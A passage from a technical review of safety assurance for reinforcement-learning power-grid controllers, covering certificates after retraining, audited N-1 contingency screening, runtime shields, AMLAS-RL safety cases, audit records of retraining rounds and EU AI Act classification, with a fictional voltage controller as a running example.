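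This method is the closest of these to power-grid use, but it requires the conventional controllers to keep the microgrid stable after each change, and its basic guarantee assumes an exact model. Stability is also weaker than the voltage requirement in the worked example, because a voltage that rises to 1.08 p.u. and then settles at 1.00 p.u. is stable but breaks the limit.

### What can be kept after each kind of change

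The table combines these results with the statistical rules from the worked example. In each case, everything not mentioned stays the same.

| Change | What engineers can keep | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: whole policy retrained | Guarantees that hold for all weights; parts of a network proof whose stored bounds still hold | The closed-loop proof and any statistical test |
| Weights or actions: policy patched in known cells | Reachable states up to the first use of a patched cell | The closed-loop proof from that step, and any statistical test |
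| Reward: revised, but policy not yet retrained | All safety results for the existing policy | Comparisons of average reward |
| Grid model: different only in known states | The policy and a probabilistic certificate, possibly with a weaker guarantee | The calculation of the certificate's lowest value in those states |
| Grid model: different in every state | Proofs about the network's output that do not use the grid model | The closed-loop proof and all simulations |
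| Operating domain: narrower | Proofs that covered every state in the old domain | Statistical tests |
| Operating domain: wider | Proofs for the old starting states and disturbances | Proofs for the added conditions, and statistical tests |
| Safety limits: stricter | Results that already meet the new limits; certificates away from the new unsafe states | Proofs near those states, including movements in and out of the repaired region |

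The first row applies whenever engineers retrain with a revised reward, however small the revision. Narrowing the operating domain never weakens a proof, but it can push a failure rate over its limit, as the growth in low-demand hours did in the worked example. If all of a controller's failures happen in summer and a quarter of the scenarios are in summer, narrowing the certificate to summer quadruples the failure rate.

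## Checking at every control decision: audited contingency screening

A new policy can cause a new operating domain, although the last table lists them as separate changes. A controller's actions help determine the grid's next state, so a new policy can move the grid into states that are missing from the calibration data, even if weather, demand and equipment stay the same. Researchers call this controller-induced distribution shift.

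The voltage team in the worked example avoided this problem because its scenarios fixed only the demand, weather and outages. Each version of the controller produced its own voltages in those scenarios, and the team counted the failures. A certificate calibrated on records of the previous controller's operation is still exposed to the problem.

### A safety margin that makes the system unsafe

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from general control theory. The system obeys $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, where $u$ is the control, and is safe as long as $x\ge 0$. The engineers' model is $\dot x=u$, which gets the direction of the effect wrong. The old policy always applies $u=-0.3$, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34.

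The engineers then build a new controller that uses 1.34 as its safety margin. Its barrier condition requires $u\ge 1.34-0.5x$, so $u$ is positive for every starting state between 0 and 1. The model predicts that this will push $x$ up, but it actually pushes $x$ down, and every run becomes unsafe. The error bound was correct for the old policy, but the new one uses larger control actions, for which the model's error is always above 1.34.

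Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' remedy is to allow for the shift in advance. Let $q$ be the error bound measured under the present policy, and let $\kappa$ limit how much the error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. The new margin must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ q+\kappa\,|r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}|$$

If the old margin is 3, the measured bound is 4 and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the new margin has to be at least 4.33. However, $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Calculating it also requires assuming that the system and the policy respond smoothly. Switching a line is not a smooth change, so the method would be hard to apply to topology control.

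Engineers can also reweight the old data, using probability ratios like those in the worked example. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, estimate a new policy's risk from records of a safe one. If the new policy would choose an action three times as often as the safe policy, a record of that action gets a weight of 3. They cap the weights, which keeps the new policy close to the safe one, and they tested the method on medical questions and molecule design. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that such corrections require quantifying the shift. That is difficult for a grid, where each action affects the states that follow. Over ten decisions with a weight of 3 each, the combined weight is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so a few records could determine the whole estimate.

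### Auditing a random sample of outages

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, EPRI, 2026) describes a method that collects new evidence at every control decision instead of estimating the shift. The method is meant to speed up N-1 checks on the output of any controller. A full check needs one AC power flow for each possible outage, which takes too long to repeat for every action a controller considers. Operators therefore often use a fast linear estimate to decide which outages need the full calculation.

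The estimate works by redistributing the lost line's flow. If a line carrying 60 megawatts trips and 40% of its flow moves to a line already carrying 50, the second line should end up with 74. Each outage gets a score based on the worst overload estimated in this way. The method then has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outages, without regard to their scores, and run the AC power flow for each. This is the audit.
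2. Use the audit results to choose a score threshold.
3. Run the AC power flow for every outage above the threshold.
4. Skip the outages below it, apart from those already audited.

The operator sets a violation budget and a confidence level. The violation budget is the largest allowed share of outages below the threshold that cause an overload. The confidence level is the minimum probability that this share stays within the budget at the chosen threshold. Manoharan's experiments mostly use a budget of 15% and a confidence level of 90%.

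The random audit is similar to the spot checks that Houdouin and Saludjian rejected as wasteful in RTE's advance testing, but here the whole guarantee depends on it. If the scores are misleading, the audit finds overloads among the low-scoring outages and the threshold is lowered, so a bad surrogate increases computing time but does not invalidate the bound.

### An example with 200 outages

Suppose a controller proposes a new operating point on a grid with 200 credible outages. The engineers audit 40 of them. They have decided beforehand to test five thresholds in order, starting with the one that has the 100 lowest-scoring outages below it. For each threshold they count the overloads found in the audit and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit, as in the worked example, but at 90% confidence:

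| Outages below the threshold | Of these, audited | Overloads found | Upper limit on the overload rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 10.9% | Accept |
| 120 | 24 | 0 | 9.1% | Accept |
| 140 | 28 | 1 | 13.2% | Accept |
| 160 | 32 | 2 | 15.8% | Stop |
| 180 | 36 | 2 | 14.1% | Not considered |

They set the threshold at 140. Of the 60 outages above it, the audit has already covered 12, so they run the other 48. The total is 88 AC power flows instead of 200.

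The last row would have passed on its own, but accepting it would break the guarantee. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) explains why the order matters. A threshold is bad if more than 15% of the outages below it cause overloads. If the engineers stop at the first failure, they can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If they could pick any threshold that passed, they could accept a bad one whenever any of the bad ones passed, and the chance of that could exceed 10%.

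The engineers could instead test all five thresholds and divide the 10% error allowance among them, as the voltage team did with its rounds. Each test would then need 98% confidence, none of the five would pass, and all 200 outages would need a full calculation. Ordered testing avoids dividing the allowance, but the engineers must fix the order and the starting point before they see the audit results.

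The starting point also needs enough audited outages below it. Even if none of them causes an overload, passing at a 15% budget requires at least 15, because $0.85^{15}$ is the first power of 0.85 below 0.1. Manoharan's procedure, as printed, starts at the lowest score, where the audit includes far too few outages, so it would stop immediately and check everything.

The minimum is 15 for a 15% budget, 22 for 10%, and 45 for 5%. In the experiments, the best of eight audit sizes is also chosen after the results are known, so the error allowance must be divided by eight. This raises the minimum at a 15% budget to 27.

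### Static certificates on three grids

Manoharan tested the method on public grid models with 118, 300 and 1,354 buses, with line ratings that made each grid N-1 secure at normal load. He then varied the load while generation only partly followed, which congested the lines. There were 173 outages per operating point on the 118-bus grid, about 268 on the 300-bus grid and about 1,750 on the 1,354-bus grid.

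A static certificate sets its threshold once, using historical data, and keeps it. This worked on the 300-bus grid. On the other two grids, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages caused overloads as conditions changed, exceeding the 15% budget.

Updating the threshold as results came in helped, but the violation rate stayed at about 50% or more in the stressed states of the 1,354-bus grid. In those states, the linear estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused overloads. These outages got the same low scores as safe ones, so no threshold could separate them.

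The audited method stayed within its budget on all three grids:

| Grid | Share of all outages that cause overloads | Share among skipped, unaudited outages | AC power flows needed, relative to a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

Manoharan gives both figures for the largest grid in different places. Only the 47% figure is consistent with the overall claim that the method saves 29% to 75% of the calculations.

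The savings closely follow the share of outages that cause overloads. The audit covered at least 20% of outages. If the method then had to calculate only the remaining outages that cause overloads, the 1,354-bus grid would need calculations for 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.34, or 47%, of its outages. The same sum gives 70% for the 118-bus grid and 23% for the 300-bus grid, close to the reported figures. Since the scores were so poor on the largest grid, much of its saving probably came from the audit itself. At a lightly loaded operating point, the audit finds no overloads and nearly all the remaining outages can be skipped, but at a stressed one it finds many and every outage has to be calculated.

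Ordinary screening on that grid skipped every outage that the linear estimate classed as safe, and 33.5% of the skipped outages caused overloads. About the same share of all outages caused overloads, so the estimate was no better than choosing at random. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. Calculating the highest-scoring outages, as many as the audited method calculated, reduced the overload rate among skipped outages to 6.8%, but without an audit nobody would have known how many to calculate.

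Manoharan also tested whether the guarantee held as often as promised, using larger groups of about 1,000 outages with repeated random audits. On the 118-bus grid, the violation rate exceeded the budget in 5.8% of 1,360 groups, within the 10% the confidence level allows. It never exceeded the budget on the other two grids.

### A change of controller

Those tests varied the load and kept the controller fixed. A separate experiment on the 300-bus grid compared two ways of dispatching generators for the same loads. The old method shared output among generators in fixed proportions. The new one minimised cost and enforced line limits only for the case where every line was in service. Switching to the new method raised the share of outages that caused overloads from 30% to 61%.

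A static certificate calibrated under the old dispatch let the violation rate among skipped outages reach 16.6%, just over the budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3%, but its saving in full calculations fell to 16%. This confirms that a new controller can invalidate an old certificate, though the failure was much milder than those caused by changes in load. The new dispatch was also a conventional optimisation, and Manoharan leaves a test with a trained controller to future work.

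The higher overload rate matters more than the small breach. The audited certificate covers only the outages that the method skips, so it stayed valid for the new dispatch even though the grid had become far less secure. An operating point can have dozens of confirmed overloads among the outages above the threshold and still get a valid certificate. Manoharan proposes rejecting the action or sending it back for a new dispatch if the violation rate is above the operator's budget.

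### What a 15% budget permits

In the 200-outage example, up to 15% of the 140 outages below the threshold, or 21, may cause overloads. The audit found one, so as many as 20 of the 112 skipped outages could still be dangerous without violating the guarantee. The actual rates in the experiments were much lower, but the certificate does not guarantee this. It also does not distinguish a 1% overload from one that would start a cascade. Manoharan suggests always calculating the outages with the worst consequences.

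An N-1 requirement applies to every outage on the list. The European Union's system operation guideline requires operators to simulate each contingency and then assess the risks, so a method that skips some contingencies cannot replace the full analysis. In North America, operators have to assess reliability in real time every 30 minutes, according to a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on control-room tools. Audited screening could be useful between full assessments or for comparing possible actions. Manoharan presents it as a way to set priorities, not as a substitute for a complete check where the rules require one.

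Tightening the budget soon removes the savings in calculations. With a 1% budget, both smaller grids needed every calculation, and the largest needed 76% of them. The voltage team's limit of 0.1% would require auditing 2,302 outages and finding no overload, but even the largest grid has fewer outages than that.

The confidence level applies to each decision separately. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and at 90% confidence the threshold could be wrong in about 29 of them. Getting 90% confidence for the whole day takes fairly little extra auditing, since the minimum audit at a 15% budget rises only from 15 outages to 50.

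The guarantee covers only thermal overloads. An outage that causes a voltage collapse without overloading a line does not count as a violation. The experiments excluded outages that disconnect part of the grid, about 5% of those on the 300-bus model. The AC power flow serves as the ground truth, so a wrong line rating in the grid model causes the same error in the audit and the full calculations.

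A full check of the 300-bus grid takes about 3 seconds, and the audited method reduces this to 0.8. The time saved may not matter for a controller that checks one action every five minutes. But if it compares 100 possible actions each time, full checks would take the entire five minutes and audited checks about 80 seconds.

### Blocking an action before it reaches the grid

Audited screening reports risks but does not choose another action. Malik's runtime shield, introduced in the first section, simulates the proposed action one step ahead and replaces it if a line would be overloaded. In Malik's stress tests on the 14-bus grid, a forced line outage made the task harder:

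| Controller | Average steps survived (maximum 200) | Average peak line loading | Actions replaced per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

(In the two-level version, one part of the controller chooses a goal for the grid's topology and another carries it out.)

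The shield more than tripled the single policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, since the average peak loading was still 114%. The appendix describes a simpler shield than the main text does. If the simulation predicts a loading above 98%, this shield blocks the action and does nothing instead. That is one likely reason for the overloads, since doing nothing after an outage may itself lead to one.

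The second and third rows differ mainly in the policy. The shield replaced the two-level controller's action only once every four episodes, so the policy must account for most of that controller's success. A stress test of the policy without the shield would have settled the question, but Malik does not report one.

On a larger grid that the policies had not seen in training, every version survived all 200 steps. Peak loading was 88% for the single policy without a shield, compared with 87% for the two-level policy with a shield. This test was too easy to show whether the shield helps. The policies were also limited to doing nothing or disconnecting one line.

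The shield also checks less than an N-1 analysis. It would approve the loading on the pair of parallel lines from the first section, since neither is overloaded until the other trips. If engineers use both methods, they should screen the action that the shield finally selects, because a replacement action leads to a different operating point than the policy's original action would.

### A retrained policy behind the same check

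*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) shows how much the results of a runtime check can change after retraining. The learned controller adjusts generators to keep frequency stable on a 140-bus model of the north-eastern North American grid. Software checks each proposed adjustment in two stages, first estimating line flows and then simulating the grid's frequency one second ahead. If the proposal fails either stage, a conventional controller takes over.

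The conventional controller took over in 0.78% of steps for the version that Shamseldein selected, and in 14% for a version independently retrained on the full dataset. For versions trained on smaller parts of the data, the share ranged from 0% to 16.4% with no clear pattern, which Shamseldein attributes to randomness in training. It was 95% to 100% for another retrained version, used to test different control intervals.

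A change in the grid can have the same effect as retraining. Shamseldein trained the controller for a grid with reduced inertia, meaning less rotating mass to slow changes in frequency. When he restored the original inertia, the system stayed within its limits, but the conventional controller took over in 99.9% of steps.

Shamseldein takes the stable frequency in all these tests as evidence that the fallback works. This evidence is weak because the simulator balances generation and demand at every step, which keeps frequency near 60 hertz under any controller. The outage tests add little evidence, since the power-flow calculation failed to converge for 19 of the 20 line losses.

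The second stage also treats all the generators as one machine, so it cannot detect regions of the grid oscillating against each other. If a retrained policy made such oscillations worse, every action could still pass both stages. Audited screening would still give a valid bound after retraining, because it draws a new audit for every decision, but it would not show whether the new policy's actions are good.

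Each retrained policy therefore still needs its own test, run with the check and the fallback in place. Engineers should record how often the check replaces an action and how many full calculations it needs, and compare both with the previous version. If the share of replaced actions rose from 0.78% to 14%, the conventional controller would be making about one decision in seven, and the certificate would have to cover frequent handovers between it and the policy. Simulating the policy without the check would also show which failures the check prevents, and so what would happen if a measurement error or an outdated grid model let one through.

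## Safety cases for reinforcement learning: recording each round for audit

After several rounds of retraining, a team has test results for several versions of its controller, and someone outside the team has to judge whether the latest is safe to use. Engineers in other industries organise such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and researchers at the University of York have since adapted the method to machine learning. None of the experiments below involves a power grid, so the grid examples are invented.

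### One claim about overloads

Suppose engineers claim that a controller lets a line overload in fewer than 0.1% of hours. They could set out their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format whose six elements *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes:

| Element | Overload example |
|---|---|
| Goal (the claim) | Version 3 keeps every line within its thermal limit in more than 99.9% of hours |
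| Context | The grid model, the operating domain and the distribution of demand, weather and outages |
| Strategy (the argument) | Show that version 3 passes in simulation, that the simulator is accurate enough, and that the installed software is the version that passed |
| Solution (the evidence) | 2,995 fresh scenarios without an overload; a comparison of simulated and measured flows; matching checksums for the tested and installed files |
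| Assumption | The line ratings are correct and measurements arrive on time |
| Justification | Why the operator accepts an overload in up to one hour in 1,000 |

The strategy is needed because the 2,995 scenarios come from a simulator, while the claim is about a real grid. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for omitting the strategy and placing evidence directly under a claim.

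Written assumptions help engineers notice when the case no longer holds, for example because a heatwave has reduced a line's rating.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is written only to approve a finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a controller's safety case should include its failed rounds, because those failures shaped the version that passed.

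### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

York's method for building such cases is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Developers have applied it in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, according to Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL:

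| Stage | Main outputs |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can implement and test |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; training plan; internal test plan; verification plan |
| 4. Model learning | Trained policy; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results; verification log |
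| 6. Deployment | Integration test results; erroneous-behaviour log |

Each stage also produces its part of the written safety argument.

The biggest change from AMLAS is in stage 3. For supervised learning, engineers prepare separate datasets for training, internal testing and verification. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the engineers write three plans instead. The training plan names the simulator, describes how episodes start and end, and lists what the developers will record. It should also make the policy visit important states often enough. The fictional voltage team's first training plan did not do this, because Line 7 was out in only 2% of scenarios.

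The developers design the reward in stage 4 and record it in the development log, along with the policy's architecture, the software libraries and the reasons for their main choices. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that stages 3 and 4 overlap, because the reward influences which states the policy visits and therefore what data it learns from.

A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work. The plan resembles the sealed test set in the worked example, but it can also include deliberately difficult cases and formal analysis. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence when more is at stake, up to having a different organisation do the verification. The team records in the verification log why it chose each test and how it kept the test data from the developers.

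Engineers start the erroneous-behaviour log before the controller enters service, listing the errors they expect based on testing so that they can plan a response to each. They add actual errors during operation. For reinforcement learning, the log must include the sequence of states before each failure, because the mistake may have come several steps earlier.

If verification fails, the team returns to whichever earlier stage contains the cause. That could mean new training scenarios in stage 3, a new reward in stage 4, or a change to the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage for every later update.

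### A delivery vehicle fails verification

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 timesteps, and in that time it has to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. The positions are random.

The developers trained a policy for 500 episodes and tested it in 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The team also used data from 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and checked whether the model met the requirements.

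| Test | Reached the destination | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Requirement* | *At least 60%* | *No more than 20 in any mission* | *At most 10%* |
| Developers' test | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to review all three plans. This makes sense because the training plan used uniformly random positions, which may have produced few starts near the obstacle. But they do not retrain the vehicle, so the example doesn't test whether a second round would fix the problem.

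The team may have to return to stage 2 as well, because the first requirement doesn't specify which starting positions it covers. With a success rate of 57.6% near the obstacle, the vehicle fails the requirement if it applies to every kind of start, but not if it applies to random missions. The voltage team avoided this ambiguity by naming the distribution $D$ in its requirement.

Even the random trials do not establish that the success rate is at least 60%. The controller succeeded in 304 of 500 trials (60.8%), so the true rate could still be as low as 57% at 95% confidence. At the same observed rate, it would take about 10,000 trials to show that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the researchers report only averages. An average of 15.5 timesteps could mean that half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 31 timesteps,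 which would break the limit. The evidence for the collision limit is stronger. The upper bound on the collision rate is about 7% in the random trials, though it is about 11% for starts near the obstacle.

An auditor would also need the code and the raw counts. The printed reward subtracts a negative cost, so hitting the obstacle would earn the vehicle 10 points. Two labels in the formal requirements are swapped, so as printed they call for a collision in at least 60% of missions. Judging by the results, both are probably misprints, but only the code could confirm this. The developers' collision rate of 7.56% is also odd, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

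Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with a physical robot. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes another adaptation of AMLAS, for a robot arm that would clear contaminated equipment at nuclear sites. At that point the researchers were working with a laboratory mock-up and a simulation.

### Matching the work to the size of the change

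Retraining a controller after deployment can invalidate its whole safety case. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that current practice would then require engineers to repeat every stage of AMLAS, however small the change. This is expensive and could discourage useful updates. They propose keeping some parts of the safety case and reassessing others, in three steps:

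1. When engineers build the first safety case, they turn its assumptions into monitors. For the voltage controller, one monitor would track how often Line 7 is out, because the certificate assumes 2% of hours.
2. When a monitor raises an alert, or the developers want a change, engineers judge which parts of the case it affects and explain their reasoning in a change impact report. They may not need to retrain. For example, they could hand over to a conventional controller whenever Line 7 is out.
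3. If they do retrain, they choose a method that limits the new assurance work, such as keeping some layers of a neural network fixed. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes existing software engineering methods that mark each part of a safety case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". In the overload example, if the policy were retrained on an unchanged grid, engineers could reuse the line ratings but would have to rerun the 2,995 scenarios. They should also recheck the comparison of simulated and measured flows, because the new policy may move the grid into states where nobody has compared them.

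Even a small change in the training data can alter a model in ways that engineers can't predict. Keeping layers fixed does not solve this. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, changing only the final factor pushed the voltage over its limit. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing such models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats how to update safety cases after deployment as an open research problem.

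*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise way to decide how much change is acceptable. The method computes a region of parameter values that all satisfy a requirement, then moves any update that falls outside the region back into it. For the two-neuron network, any final factor from −0.05 to 0.05 keeps the predicted voltage between 0.95 and 1.05, provided the other weights don't change. If retraining produced a factor of 0.051, the method would set it to 0.05, and the engineers would not need a new proof.

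The tests covered image and text classification, where the requirement concerned average performance. For a closed-loop grid controller, the region would have to guarantee the grid's response as well as the network's outputs. No such result for a grid appears to exist.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The evidence includes a controlled procedure for updates and rollbacks, regression tests, and a record of who approved the release. Another condition is "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the previous version, which is weak because small tests rarely produce significant results.

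In the voltage team's second round, the new version failed five low-demand scenarios that the old one had passed. Even if the two versions agreed in every other low-demand scenario, a standard two-sided test on the paired results would give a p-value of $2\times0.5^5=0.0625$. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the regression would not count as significant.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend a non-inferiority test. The new version passes only if there is enough evidence that any loss in performance from the old one is within a tolerance chosen in advance. They simulated an update that was slightly too harmful in one of 32 categories. A rule that tested for significant harm approved it 99.7% of the time, while the non-inferiority test approved it 2.6% of the time. The non-inferiority test needs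 more data, however, and in their digit-recognition experiments it rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy.

### A sample record for one round

The record below covers the third round of the fictional voltage controller. Several entries come from the documentation format proposed in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022). Developers update a Reward Report whenever the system changes, and explain each change in a changelog. EPRI's planned risk file would share some of these entries. Entries marked "Synthesis" follow from the earlier sections, not from a published template.

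| Entry | Sample content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, code and simulator | Policy VC-3; training code 8f2c; simulator 4.1; grid model 12; random seed 17 | Links between versions: Lee and colleagues. Exact identifiers: synthesis |
| Data | Training set T-3; certification set C-3, drawn by the test team after it froze the policy | Separation from developers: Hawkins and colleagues. Order of events: synthesis |
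| Claim | Fails in under 0.1% of scenarios from $D$, with 95% confidence over three planned rounds | Limits and error allowance fixed before the test: Zhang and colleagues |
| Failure | VC-2 let voltage exceed 1.05 p.u. in 5 of 4,093 scenarios, all at very low demand | Imrie and colleagues |
| Diagnosis | The heavier low-voltage penalty taught VC-2 to keep voltages high; VC-1 passes all five scenarios | Lee and colleagues |
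| Reward change | High-voltage penalty now four times as large, matching the low-voltage penalty | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Sampling change | Very low demand up from 5% to 15% of training; Line 7 outages still 20%; $D$ unchanged | Training plan: Imrie and colleagues. Separate entry for $D$: synthesis |
| All attempts | VC-1: 37 failures (31 with Line 7 out, 6 at evening peak). VC-2: 5 failures. VC-3: none. Three other candidates dropped after development tests | Failed tests: Zhang and colleagues. Dropped candidates: synthesis |
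| Fresh test | 4,093 new scenarios, no failures | Zhang and colleagues |
| Regression test | VC-3 passes all 42 earlier failures | Lee and colleagues |
| Remaining limits | No measurement errors in the simulator; only about 205 low-demand scenarios, so the failure rate in those hours could be 1.5% | Limitations: Gilbert and colleagues. Separate bound for low demand: synthesis |
| Triggers for reassessment | Very low demand in more than 5% of hours; any new line or solar farm | Gilbert and colleagues; Picardi and colleagues |
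| Approver | Name, role and date; any objections from the test team | Approval: Lee and colleagues. Objections: synthesis |
| Rollback version | The conventional controller in service before VC-3, with its settings | Keeping the existing version: Zhang and colleagues. Retesting it: synthesis |

The rollback version can't be VC-1 or VC-2, since both failed their tests. Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps the existing version if an update fails, so a failed update can't make control worse. But the existing version may no longer suit the grid. If solar output has grown since engineers approved the conventional controller, they should test it on current scenarios before relying on it as a fallback.

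### What an auditor could reconstruct

A final test report might include only VC-3's clean result and omit the two failed rounds, so readers would trust the result more than they should. This overconfidence can be much greater when there are more attempts. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates, all tested on the same data with no correction, and the search approved one in 97.5% of trials. A report on the approved candidate alone would have shown only that it passed.

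The auditor could also find a problem that nobody investigated. VC-1 failed six scenarios at evening peak, but the team's diagnosis covered only Line 7. The six failures disappeared in VC-2, perhaps because the heavier low-voltage penalty happened to fix them. In the third round, the team raised the high-voltage penalty to the same level, which may have partly undone that fix. VC-3 passed the same six scenarios, but the auditor would have good reason to ask for more tests at evening peak.

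Because the team changed the reward and the training scenarios together, the auditor can't tell from the record which change fixed the low-demand failures. A later engineer would need to know this before undoing one of the changes. With the code, data and simulator versions, the auditor could ask the team to retrain with each change separately, preferably with several random seeds, since the New England agents behaved quite differently under the same reward. The auditor could also rerun the certification test and check that the installed policy is the one that passed.

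The audit depends on the team recording failures it might prefer to leave out. One safeguard is for a separate test team to number the certification sets and log each one before anyone sees the result. If the record lists only sets C-1, C-2 and C-4, the auditor can ask what happened to C-3.

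## When a changed controller must be assessed again: European and North American rules

The voltage team chose its own triggers for reassessment, such as a new line or more hours of very low demand, but the law can add others. The closest binding rules are the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in many sectors, and a North American reliability standard for automatic schemes that protect the grid. Neither mentions learned grid controllers, so applying them takes some interpretation.

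### Which grid controllers are high-risk

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) places extensive duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Annex III, point 2, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The provider is the company that develops the system and the deployer is the company that uses it, so a grid company that trains its own controller is both.

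*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

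A controller that curtails wind farms to stop a line from overheating has a protective purpose, but one that only reduces transmission losses, within limits that separate software enforces, probably falls outside the class. The Jiangsu agents served both purposes by correcting voltages and reducing losses. A system like that isn't used solely for optimisation, so the exclusion would not apply.

The definition covers danger to property, but the exception for dangerous optimisers mentions only health and safety. An optimiser whose worst error would burn out a transformer without endangering anyone might therefore stay outside the class.

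For most grid controllers, the bigger question is whether the potential to cause a blackout is enough to make a system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), it does not seem to be. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whether by detecting dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another safety system. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances. Its errors could affect grid stability and disrupt the supply, but the Commission does not classify it as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm.

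There are good arguments against applying this to controllers. Recital 55, which explains the purpose of the classification, refers to failures that endanger life and health on a large scale, and a long winter blackout could do that. A controller that sends commands also has a more direct effect than a forecast. The draft's list of functions leaves out components that qualify only because their failure is dangerous, although the Act includes them.

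The draft guidelines are not final. According to law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 June 2026, before the revised definition became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

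### From giving advice to sending commands

None of the Commission's electricity examples is a controller that operates equipment. The nearest comparison comes from road traffic:

| Example | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only informs decisions |
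| Warning a control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and does not act itself |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analysing traffic flow without changing anything | No | It only provides insights |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, which shows that the boundary is unsettled. In the clearer traffic examples, a system that changes the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses the traffic is not. By analogy, a voltage agent could be outside the high-risk class when it advises operators and inside it once its commands go straight to equipment. The change from advice to closed-loop control might then trigger the Act's duties even if the policy's parameters stay the same.

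Under the draft, the decision whether a controller is a safety component should take account of any backup that could prevent the physical damage. Most power lines have protection devices that disconnect them before they are damaged, so if these count as backups, few grid controllers would be safety components. However, these devices protect the equipment better than the supply, because disconnecting one line can overload others.

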